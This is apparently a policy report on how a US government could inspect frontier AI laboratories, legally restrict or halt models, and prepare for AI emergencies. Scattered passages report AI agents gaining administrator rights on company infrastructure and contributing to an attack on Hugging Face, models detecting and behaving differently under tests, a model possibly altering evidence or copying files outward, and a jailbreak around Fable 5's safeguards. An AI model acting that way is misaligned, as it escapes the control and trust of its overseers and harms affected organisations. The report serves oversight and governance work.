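A whistleblower could be faster. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers whistleblowers one of the best ways to detect secret AI projects. He suggests copying the Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.

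Employees will not come forward if they expect to lose their jobs. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, their former colleagues may now hesitate to talk to an inspector.

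The team would need machine-learning researchers, computer-security specialists, trained interviewers and lawyers. The government should choose them. A company could reasonably object to an examiner who owned shares in a competitor. But if it could approve every member, as OpenAI does with Transluce's staff, it could keep out the people most likely to find a problem.

### Preserving the records

Examiners should secure the evidence before asking questions. In the first hours, they would tell the company to stop all automatic deletion and to keep its logs, internal messages and checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model from different stages of training. Federal law already makes it a crime to destroy records to obstruct a federal investigation. The law would deter most managers, but messages already deleted under a routine 30-day policy would still be missing.

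Records can also disappear by accident, as they did in the OpenAI case. Many of METR's transcripts had gaps, partly because the agents' software environments had restarted. Most lacked times for individual actions, so the researchers had to reconstruct those times.

Unlike bank or factory inspectors, examiners at an AI laboratory must also guard against the models, which may be able to change the evidence. OpenAI reported that its agents had gained administrator rights on part of the company's infrastructure by 19 July, the day before the company copied the message records that METR later used. Examiners should therefore copy the logs early to storage that neither the staff nor the company's models can alter. They could also record a digital fingerprint of each file, which would reveal any later change.

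### What examiners need to see

A laboratory that wanted to mislead inspectors would not have to refuse them entry. It could show them real but incomplete records.

| Subject | What examiners need | What a laboratory could withhold or hide | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | A list of all large runs, with code, data, computing used and checkpoints | An unfinished run, or one in a rented data centre | Compare the list with cloud bills and electricity use |
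| Internal deployments | Every model that staff or agents use, and what each is allowed to do | A research model that it never planned to release | Examine usage logs and ask the engineers |
| Security of model weights | Who can copy the weights, and the record of who has | Exceptions to the written policy | Try to copy a dummy file under supervision |
| Incident logs | All incidents and near misses, with the company's response | Incidents that it filed as ordinary software faults | Search internal messages for events missing from the log |
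| Safety evaluations | Raw results, including bad ones, and the exact model version | Failed tests, or tests on a weaker version | Rerun a random sample |

The incident log may be the best place to start. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. With the full log and the messages around each entry, examiners could learn within days how many of the 80 alleged incidents were serious.

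Companies will also withhold some information openly. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agreement with Apollo lets OpenAI refuse information because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". Each reason is legitimate in some cases, but together they could cover nearly everything in the table, so the examiners would need someone outside the company to settle disputes within hours.

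### Tests and interviews

Examiners can run their own tests on a model, but in a few days they would learn less from these than from the company's records. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much beyond the test's particular settings. Models are also getting better at detecting tests, so one that behaved well during an inspection might behave differently in its ordinary work, for which logs already exist.

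It would still be worthwhile for examiners to run a few tests, such as repeating the company's most important safety tests to check the results and trying the model with its safeguards switched off. Laboratories can provide the access for this. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

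Examiners can use interviews to learn which records to ask for. They should choose which engineers to interview and speak to each one alone or with the engineer's own lawyer, not the company's. METR proposed private staff interviews to the developers in October. Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, by contrast, if an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

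OpenAI has some reason for this rule, since an engineer may misremember or know only some of the facts. Government inspectors would do better to record what the engineer said, ask the company to respond, and report both.

### Findings and follow-up

The examiners' report should separate what they confirmed, what they doubt and what they could not check. They would probably need to write two versions, a complete one for officials and a public one without trade secrets or details that could help an attacker. Transluce will similarly give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

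A rapid inspection's first report can cover only part of what a full investigation would. METR thinks a full investigation of an incident could take weeks or months, but that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A full investigation would trace the behaviour back to particular training runs and check whether the planned repairs deal with the cause. A rapid inspection should aim to establish whether the danger is continuing and whether the company has it under control.

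The examiners follow up by returning to see whether the repairs work. They should set a date for the return visit before they leave, and keep the sealed records until then so that they can compare the company's systems before and after the repairs.

### Nuclear, banking and chemical-weapons inspections

Governments have long inspected dangerous or secretive businesses, and three of their inspection systems offer different models for AI. As Scher notes, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. The commission's rules give these inspectors the same immediate access as regular employees and forbid the plant to warn staff that an inspector is coming.

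Bank examiners can go through all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. At the largest banks, teams of examiners work on site year-round.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's emergency procedure, any member country can request a challenge inspection of a site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. No country has ever requested one. The convention's time limits give the host much more time than "short notice" suggests.

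| Model | Notice | Time limit | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors at nuclear plants | None | None; a permanent post | Equivalent to a regular employee's |
| Bank examiners | No fixed period in law; examiners usually request documents first | A full examination at least every 12 months for large banks; continuous at the largest | All the bank's affairs, with testimony under oath |
| Chemical-weapons challenge inspections | At least 12 hours before the team reaches the country | Up to 108 hours from arrival to entry, then up to 84 hours on site unless both sides extend it | Managed access, with protection for secrets |

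A host country could therefore have about five days between the first notice and inspectors entering the site. This may be acceptable for a chemical plant, where equipment is heavy and chemicals leave traces, but an AI laboratory could move a model to another continent and rewrite its logs in that time.

The convention is also unsuitable because managed access lets the host cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers, which would leave inspectors at an AI laboratory with little useful to examine. But one of its principles is still useful. The host cannot refuse an inspection, and when it protects a secret, it must offer another way to answer the inspectors' question.

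The nuclear model transfers better. A resident inspector who already had an account on the company's systems and knew its engineers could save an emergency team several days. The ban on warning staff would also suit AI, since a company can delete files faster than it can hide equipment. But nuclear inspectors check a slowly changing reactor against detailed licence conditions, whereas frontier laboratories have no such conditions and may change a model every week.

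Anthropic prefers the comparison with banks but concedes that it is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Outsiders cannot understand the risks of a laboratory or a large bank as well as its own staff do. But bank examiners work for a regulator that can order changes, while METR's six evaluators can only publish their findings.

### What examiners can verify with technology

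Scher's paper covers 28 possible ways to check that nobody is doing AI research forbidden under an international agreement. A presidential inspection would be much narrower, but several of these methods would suit it.

Examiners could easily arrange interviews and collect written statements, signed by several employees from different parts of the company, that the company is not doing the forbidden work. Scher warns that a highly competent adversary could defeat these measures. In an inspection, the statements might be most useful when an engineer refuses to sign, because that would show the examiners where to look.

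AI could also screen a company's code and report to the examiners only what matters to the inspection. This could protect trade secrets while covering far more code than people could read. The examiners would have to be sure that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked or tampered with the AI.

Methods for monitoring what AI chips are doing need considerable research before anyone can rely on them. Even then, they would cover only chips whose location the inspectors knew. Scher cites a finding that developers made around half of the algorithmic innovations in the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using less computing power than eight H100s, a common AI chip, provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

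Examiners could not prove that a laboratory has no secret experiments, but they could check its largest training runs with much more confidence, because those runs need whole data centres, whose electricity bills and leases are hard to hide. The largest runs also matter most to the risk of a catastrophe involving the most capable models.

### An illustrative ten-day inspection

The following example is hypothetical, and no agency has adopted the procedure it describes. Suppose an employee reports that a model used only inside a laboratory has been copying files to outside computers. The president's officials have legal authority to enter the laboratory, perhaps through a clause in a federal contract. They send 26 people: two leaders, two lawyers, eight security and forensic specialists, eight machine-learning researchers, four interviewers and two records analysts.

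| Day | Task | Main staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliver the notice, stop automatic deletion and copy the logs to sealed storage | Security specialists, lawyers |
| 2 | List every large training run and internal model, and compare the list with computing bills | Researchers, records analysts |
| 3–4 | Trace the outside connections, draw a random sample of logs and begin interviews | Security specialists, interviewers |
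| 5 | Tell officials whether the copying is continuing | Leaders |
| 5–7 | Rerun key safety tests, check the security of the weights and finish interviews | Researchers, security specialists, interviewers |
| 8 | Request missing records and resolve contradictions | Whole team |
| 9 | Let the company correct errors and identify trade secrets | Lawyers, leaders |
| 10 | Deliver the findings, list what remains unknown and set a date to return | Leaders |

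This comes to 260 working days on site, compared with 18 for METR's three researchers at OpenAI. Two pairs of interviewers, each pair seeing two people a day from day 3 to day 7, could speak to 20 employees, whereas METR spoke to nine.

The team still could not read everything. Models process text in tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word, and many of the OpenAI transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A person would need about 50 hours to read one million. If the laboratory had 1,300 transcripts of one million tokens each, and all 26 people did nothing but read for ten hours a day, they would finish about 4 percent of the transcripts in ten days.

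The examiners would therefore have to use AI for most of the reading, as METR did. They should use a model from a different developer, so that the model under suspicion does not review its own conduct, and run it on machines with no outside connection. People would then check a random sample of the reviewing model's work.

The fifth day is the most important in this plan because, if the copying is continuing, officials need to know before they have a polished report. Whether they could then make the company stop the model is a separate legal question.

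### Does the government have enough experts?

The government could probably staff no more than one inspection at a time. CAISI, the obvious source of staff, had a troubled 2026, and the companies employ many of the people who best understand frontier models. Some critics think even six full-time evaluators are too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that such a team would spend most of its time just keeping up with the company's documents. His firm sells security services, but METR's experience at OpenAI supports his claim.

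Only the eight machine-learning researchers in the illustrative team need very rare skills. The NSA and the FBI already employ forensic specialists, and federal law enforcement has plenty of experienced interviewers. The government could pay outside researchers to train with these specialists and interviewers and be on call for an emergency.

Many of those researchers would come from METR, Apollo and similar groups, which now work inside the companies they might have to inspect. Someone embedded at Anthropic would know its systems well but might have overlooked the problem under investigation. For each inspection, the government would need people who had not recently worked at that laboratory, and it would have to recruit them beforehand.

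### Would an inspection leak trade secrets?

Reuters reported that before Anthropic agreed terms with METR, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because the companies feared exposing trade secrets. Anthropic also withholds its model architecture from evaluators, partly because they may work for other companies, according to Clubic.

Examiners could avoid most of the danger by working on the company's own machines and never copying the weights. METR's team at Anthropic is separated even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. The government could separate its examiners in the same way and bar them from joining a competitor for a year. The sealed logs would be the weak point, since foreign spies would want them too. They should stay in the company's building, under a lock that neither side can open alone.

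These precautions would not always satisfy a company, because some secrets are also evidence. If a new training method made a model deceptive, for example, examiners could not explain the danger without learning about the method. The company's interest in secrecy is a good reason to limit how many people see such details and to keep them out of the public report, but not to withhold them from the examiners altogether.

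### Would the findings soon be out of date?

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model, shortly before release, could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A ten-day inspection would look further back, because examiners would read the records of training and internal use. But it would reveal nothing about training runs that began after it ended.

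A laboratory could also behave carefully while the examiners were there and become less careful after they left. Unannounced return visits would make this riskier for the company, especially if the examiners came back whenever it began a much larger training run or gave its AI agents new powers. But each visit would take up the time of the same scarce experts.

Resident evaluators would deal with this problem much better, and could notice the early signs that justify sending a larger team. However, they might grow too friendly with the staff they see every day, while an emergency team would not have time to. If the government could fund only one of the two, residents would be the better choice for routine oversight, because an emergency team arrives only after someone has noticed that something is wrong.

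## Legal power to restrict or stop a model

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign nationals, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

The department relied on export controls, which Congress designed to keep sensitive technology from foreign countries. A president might try several other powers, but Congress did not write any of them for AI, and most work better against a foreign customer or a defense supplier than against a model inside an American laboratory.

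### The June order against Anthropic

Anthropic had released the models on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners working on cyber defense. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. The law firm HSF Kramer says the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply.

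The department did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein (*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026) thinks it most likely used the Export Administration Regulations, which it administers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. These rules let it send a company an "is informed" letter, which requires a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but it had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

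The regulations also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. That would explain why the order applied to Anthropic's foreign employees.

It is much less clear that a customer abroad who types a question into a model receives an export. The model's weights are the clearest case of controlled technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. An answer that helped someone carry out a cyberattack might also count, because the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Ordinary answers fit that definition less easily. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners' remote use of American software, and in January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to change that. Rozenshtein concludes that the department could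 justify a ban on all foreign use only as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to block dangerous answers.

Anthropic negotiated rather than suing, so it never put these questions to a judge. HSF Kramer reports that Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over its loss of access. Such cases are difficult because Congress exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. A company can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its authority under the statute.

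### How dangerous was the flaw?

The letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, later gave the government's side, saying that a trusted partner had shown how to jailbreak Fable in a way that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

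Anthropic described the same jailbreak as narrow. By its account, the technique led Fable to find a small number of minor software flaws, most or all of them already known, and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then asked eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, to write that code, and all eight produced the same demonstration. Anthropic did not mention in either public statement that the government had asked it to fix or withdraw the model.

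These were Anthropic's own tests, and the company had a strong incentive to play down the danger. But the government has offered no public evidence against them, and Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the government's own evaluators, agreed that Fable's safeguards were extremely strong. The public evidence therefore favors Anthropic's position on this flaw. Whether the company refused a reasonable request to fix it is still in dispute.

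### How the order ended

On 26 June the government let a set of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

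The department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Trump's order of 2 June had left early access entirely to developers, but the department secured it from Anthropic in less than three weeks by shutting down two of the company's products.

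Other developers noticed, and on 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration, although no public order required it to. This informal pressure may be the government's most effective power over a model. It is also the hardest to challenge, because a company that agrees to a request has no order to contest in court.

However, the June order stopped Fable partly by accident, because it did not forbid Americans to use the model. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it can collect information about users' nationality. If it can identify which users are citizens next time, the same order would leave the model running for US citizens in the United States. The order would also do little about a danger like the July attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test that American staff could have run by themselves.

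An export order would not help much once a developer had published a model's weights. Export regulations generally do not cover technology that is already public, and nobody could recall the copies people had downloaded.

### Title I of the Defense Production Act

Title I of the DPA lets the president require a company to accept contracts he considers necessary for the national defense and perform them before its other work. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities. He does not have to declare an emergency, and he can use the power on any company able to do the work.

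Title I is therefore much better suited to obtaining a model than to stopping one. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the DPA at a meeting on 24 February to get the company to supply Claude without its restrictions on military use, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

The power to allocate goods is more promising. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to stop companies from exporting respirators and surgical gloves without its approval. A president might similarly forbid a developer to sell a model with strong hacking abilities to anyone except hospitals, banks and other defenders.

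Respirators were scarce, but a model is not, because its developer can copy it at almost no cost. Before the president can use Title I of the Defense Production Act to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must find that it is scarce and essential to the national defense, and that he cannot otherwise meet defense needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply. The computing power to run a model is scarce, but that is a reason to ration computers rather than to restrict the model. The required findings do not include danger to the public.

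A president could also try to stop a training run indirectly by ordering so much defense work from a laboratory's data centre that no capacity was left. But Commerce Department rules forbid officials to use these priority orders to buy more than they need, and a judge would probably recognize the order as a pretext. Title I was due to expire on 11 December, as was the Title VII power to demand information.

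### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

To use IEEPA, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least in substantial part from outside the United States. The president can then investigate, block or prohibit dealings in any property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The law binds both Americans and foreigners who take part in such dealings.

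IEEPA would therefore suit an order that forbids American companies from selling customers in China a model or the computing power to train one. It could also stop a foreign investor from obtaining a model's weights. It is a poor fit for a model that an American company trains on its own computers and sells to Americans, or for one that escapes from a laboratory in California.

Government lawyers might argue that the law applies to frontier laboratories because they have foreign shareholders. They could cite *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), in which a federal appeals court let the Treasury freeze an Illinois charity's assets because foreigners stood to benefit from them. But the government suspected that charity of supporting terrorism abroad. A minority stake held by an ordinary foreign investor would be a weak reason to shut down an American company's model, and officials would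 still have to show that the threat came from abroad.

Congress also exempted personal communications and "informational materials" from IEEPA. In 2020 federal judges relied on these exemptions to block Trump's attempt to ban TikTok. A laboratory would argue that a model's answers are information too.

### Section 706 of the Communications Act

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to a general off-switch, but it applies to networks rather than to AI. In a proclaimed national emergency, the president can close radio stations or have the government take them over. He can do the same to wire communication facilities, including cables, only if he proclaims a war or the threat of one. In either case, the government must compensate the owners. Congress added the wire power in January 1942, a few weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

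Most traffic between a data centre and its users travels by cable, so a president who wanted to cut off a model would normally need the wire power. He might plausibly proclaim a threat of war if a foreign government were using AI to attack American power stations, but he would struggle to do so if an American company had lost control of its own agents.

The Act defines wire communication to include equipment and services connected with a transmission. A government lawyer could argue that this covers a data centre that answers users' requests over the internet. It would be much harder to make this argument for a training run, which involves little outside communication. Closing the outside cables would isolate the model but would not stop the run.

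Section 706 might be useful in the worst case of loss of control, when agents have spread to computers with many owners. An order to a single laboratory would then achieve little, but closing part of the network might slow the agents down. The closure would also cut off hospitals and banks that use the same cables, and perhaps the people trying to repair the damage.

### The supply-chain-risk designation

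A supply-chain-risk designation lets an agency remove a supplier's products from its own systems and from the work its contractors do for it. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. It did so because Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, not because Claude was too dangerous to use.

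The two laws have different triggers. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it.

Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation in California. Judge Rita Lin ruled in its favour in March and again, in a final judgment, on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it, had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and had no basis for treating it as an adversary. The government's only written justification was a four-page memorandum, and by the end of the case the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also noted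 that Hegseth had proposed using the DPA days before the designation, which would have implied that the company was essential to national security.

Anthropic did worse in Washington, where it challenged the section 4713 designation. In April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined to block it while the case continued. The court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

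On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the law does not require a bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the case turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she took "manipulate" to mean deliberate subversion or deception, given that it appears next to words such as "sabotage".

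Henderson's reading seems better, because the majority's would cover many ordinary products. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that any developer able to send software updates could now count as a supply-chain risk. Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon against Lin's decision in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that the military cannot plan around a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed it was free to do.

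On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the section 4713 designation remains in force and the section 3252 designation does not.

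Neither designation stops Anthropic from training models, using them internally or selling them to the public. The company's reported valuation rose above $900 billion after the Pentagon excluded it. Hegseth had originally gone further and banned defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military. That ban might have interfered with training, because Amazon supplies Anthropic with computing power and is also a defense contractor. Lin ruled that the law did not give Hegseth the power to impose it.

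### The powers compared

The table includes export controls for comparison. "Internal deployment" and "training run" refer to those of an American laboratory.

| Power | Trigger | Whom it binds | Domestic release | Internal deployment | Training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | A Commerce Department decision that an export needs a licence; no emergency required | Anyone who exports controlled technology or releases it to foreigners in the US | Only indirectly, if the company cannot separate foreign users from Americans | Foreign staff only | Foreign staff only |
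| DPA Title I | A presidential finding about defense needs, with further findings to control the civilian market | Any company able to do the work | Possibly, by allocation; untested for AI | Doubtful | Doubtful; only by taking over computing capacity |
| IEEPA | A declared emergency over a threat substantially from abroad | Anyone dealing in property with a foreign interest | No, if the company and users are American | No, without a foreign interest | No, unless, for example, the run is for a foreign customer |
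| Section 706 | For cables, a proclaimed war or threat of war; for radio, any proclaimed national emergency | Owners of communications facilities | Yes, by cutting connections | Only where the model works through those connections | Doubtful; could isolate the run |
| Section 3252 designation | A risk that an adversary will subvert a military system | The Pentagon and its contractors, in military work | No | No | No |
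| Section 4713 designation | A risk that any person will sabotage or manipulate a product | The agency and its contractors, in work for the agency | No | No | No |

Of the cases in the table, a training run that uses American staff, American computers and no foreign money is the hardest to stop. This is also the case in which campaigners who fear loss of control want government action the most. None of these laws clearly lets a president order a halt, so the shutdown bills in Congress would create a new power.

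### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, judges will not read a vague law as giving the executive a power of great economic or political importance. The government has to show that Congress clearly authorized that power. Forcing a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars to stop developing its main product would very likely be a major question.

The most relevant recent case is *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the U.S. Supreme Court's February 2026 ruling against Trump's tariffs, but its significance is easy to overstate. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) allows the president to "regulate" imports, and the government argued that this included taxing them. The majority replied that the law lists many specific powers but doesn't mention tariffs, and that when Congress delegates tariff powers, it does so expressly and with limits.

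Only Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine. The other three justices in the majority thought ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough. Roberts therefore had no majority for his statement that the doctrine applies to emergency laws too, or for his suggestion that courts should be sceptical when a president cites an emergency to take over Congress's powers (SCOTUSblog, *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs*, 2026).

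The ruling leaves intact IEEPA's power to block foreign transactions, because the statute includes the words "block" and "prohibit". An order forbidding a Chinese company to use an American model would rest on those words. An order halting a domestic training run would need a much more inventive reading of the statute and would have no precedent. One of Roberts's reasons for rejecting the tariffs was that no president had found the power to impose them in IEEPA in its half-century of existence, and a laboratory would make the same argument about training runs.

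Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could require approval for frontier models. They are probably right about a permanent, industry-wide system. A short order against one model during an actual attack would be a narrower use of power, and judges might hesitate to block it while the danger lasted. But the president would still need statutory authority, because the steel-seizure case left little room to act on the Constitution alone.

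### Are code and weights speech?

A laboratory could also argue that an order against a model violates the First Amendment. In the best-known case, from the 1990s, the government told the mathematician Daniel Bernstein that under export controls he needed a licence to publish his encryption program, Snuffle. A district court held that his code was speech, and an appeals panel agreed that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a rule that blocks speech in advance. The appeals court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the judges could settle the question, so the case set no binding precedent.

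Bernstein's argument depended on other researchers being able to read his source code and learn from it. Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms for the same reason, but not its weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an explanation. A laboratory might reply that a compressed film is speech even though people cannot read the file. But a player turns that file back into the film its makers wanted people to see, while a model's developers have not written its answers, which weakens the comparison.

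Even if model weights counted as speech, the government could still regulate what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program that broke DVD copy protection was speech, but upheld an order against posting it online because the order was aimed at the program's function. The government could make a similar argument for an order against a model that breaks into computers.

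When an order affects the public, users have a stronger First Amendment claim than the developer. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect text that people use a model to create, and by Anthropic's account the June order shut down a model it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A court would ask why the government could not block only the dangerous requests. An order to stop an internal model or a training run would raise a much weaker free-speech objection, because no member of the public is using the model, but the president's statutory power is weakest over training runs.

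The government would face the strictest test if it tried to classify AI research and ban its publication. Mark and Scher explain that it would have to prove a direct, immediate and irreparable danger to the public. A method for making a pathogen might meet that test, but a general advance in training methods probably would not.

### Is the power arbitrary or political?

The main objection to the June order is that nobody outside the government knew what standard Anthropic had failed to meet. Rozenshtein considered the legal basis plausible but called the order a "standardless export letter" based on disputed facts and personality conflicts. The government reportedly had no plans to apply the same controls to other models with comparable hacking abilities. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

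None of this proves the Commerce Department acted out of spite. Its officials may have believed Amazon's report, and they lifted the order fairly quickly. But in Judge Lin's view, the same administration had already punished Anthropic for its public criticism, though the D.C. Circuit found no such motive behind the designation it reviewed. A president with an undefined power to shut down models could use it to favour one company over another, or to make a company change its model's answers about him.

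Five Democratic senators made a broader complaint in a letter to the administration on 3 August, released by the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026). They accepted that officials might have been responding to real security concerns, but objected to a process that was "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable". They warned that businesses that cannot rely on American models will turn to Chinese ones, and noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June order.

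The share price is weak evidence because it reflects what investors expected rather than what customers did. But the senators' point about reliability should worry an administration whose main argument against regulation is the race with China. A hospital or foreign government choosing a model for the next five years would have good reason to consider that the US government switched one off on a Friday evening.

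### Speed and safeguards

The administration's best reply is that emergencies leave no time for hearings. A working jailbreak can spread online in hours, while a court case can take months. The D.C. Circuit accepted a similar argument in September, when it held that the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic first and hear its objections later, but Lin saw no urgency that could justify denying the company a hearing. Even the senators want the government to be able to act quickly when a danger is real.

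The need for speed can justify issuing an order on the first evening without a hearing. But the government published no findings in the next 18 days, which was plenty of time for officials to write some.

The senators asked for public standards for imposing, narrowing and lifting restrictions. These standards should distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk, and should treat comparable models alike. Anthropic has proposed scoring a jailbreak on four points: how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, a low score on the first point would have counted heavily against the June order. The government should check a company's scale before adopting it, but even an imperfect published scale would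 make it harder to treat two similar models differently.

Written findings would give the company something specific to answer. Officials could put sensitive details in a classified annex, as the senators suggested for the administration's reply to their letter. The senators also asked how the administration records the changes it informally asks developers to make. This matters just as much, because a developer may agree to an informal request before anyone issues an order.

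Their questions about review covered notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, deadlines for decisions and an appeal. Dario Amodei wants third-party assessments and protection against political favouritism. An outside evaluator could have repeated Amazon's test on other models within a day or two and told both sides whether Fable was unusually dangerous.

The senators did not ask for an expiry date, but one may be the simplest safeguard. When a federal judge issues a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, it lapses after 14 days at most unless the judge extends it for good reason or the other side consents to an extension. On that timetable, the June order would have ended on 26 June unless officials had explained why they still needed it. A laboratory might try to wait out the deadline instead of fixing the problem, so officials should be able to renew the order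 if they can show that the danger continues.

Trump could adopt all these safeguards by instructing the Commerce Department to follow them. But executive orders usually include a clause stating that they create no rights enforceable in court, so a company would have little recourse if officials ignored the instructions in the next emergency.

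## National preparedness for an AI emergency

An order to stop a model would do little against AI agents that had already spread to other people's computers, or against a dangerous model developed abroad. In either case, the damage would depend mostly on how well hospitals, utilities and government agencies had prepared.

Preparedness depends on a chain of steps. Somebody has to detect the danger, report it to officials who can act, and decide what to do. Responders then contain the damage and help people recover. A country with excellent emergency teams can still fail if the first report reaches an official who does not understand it. Detection, the first step, was slow in July because OpenAI did not promptly recognize its own agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face.

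### What researchers found missing in 2024

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how the federal government would cope with three hypothetical emergencies. In the first, a company uses an AI system to automate its own research. The system improves faster than the staff can follow, earlier versions design most of the security measures meant to contain it, and the company loses control. In the second, a developer pauses work on a similar model because its safeguards are not ready, and a foreign power steals the weights with an insider's help. In the third, a company publishes the weights of a model trained to refuse questions about biological weapons, and within months someone finds a cheap way around the refusals.

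The paper found gaps in detection, in passing warnings upward, and in response. Biden's reporting order, then still in force, required companies to share the results of formal safety tests, but not a dangerous ability that an engineer noticed by chance during development. A junior official who heard about such an ability might not know whom to tell. A senior official might dismiss the warning, especially if it was that a model had become very good at AI research, which does not sound like a threat to national security. Officials had only recently begun to consider many of these risks, so they had little idea how to respond.

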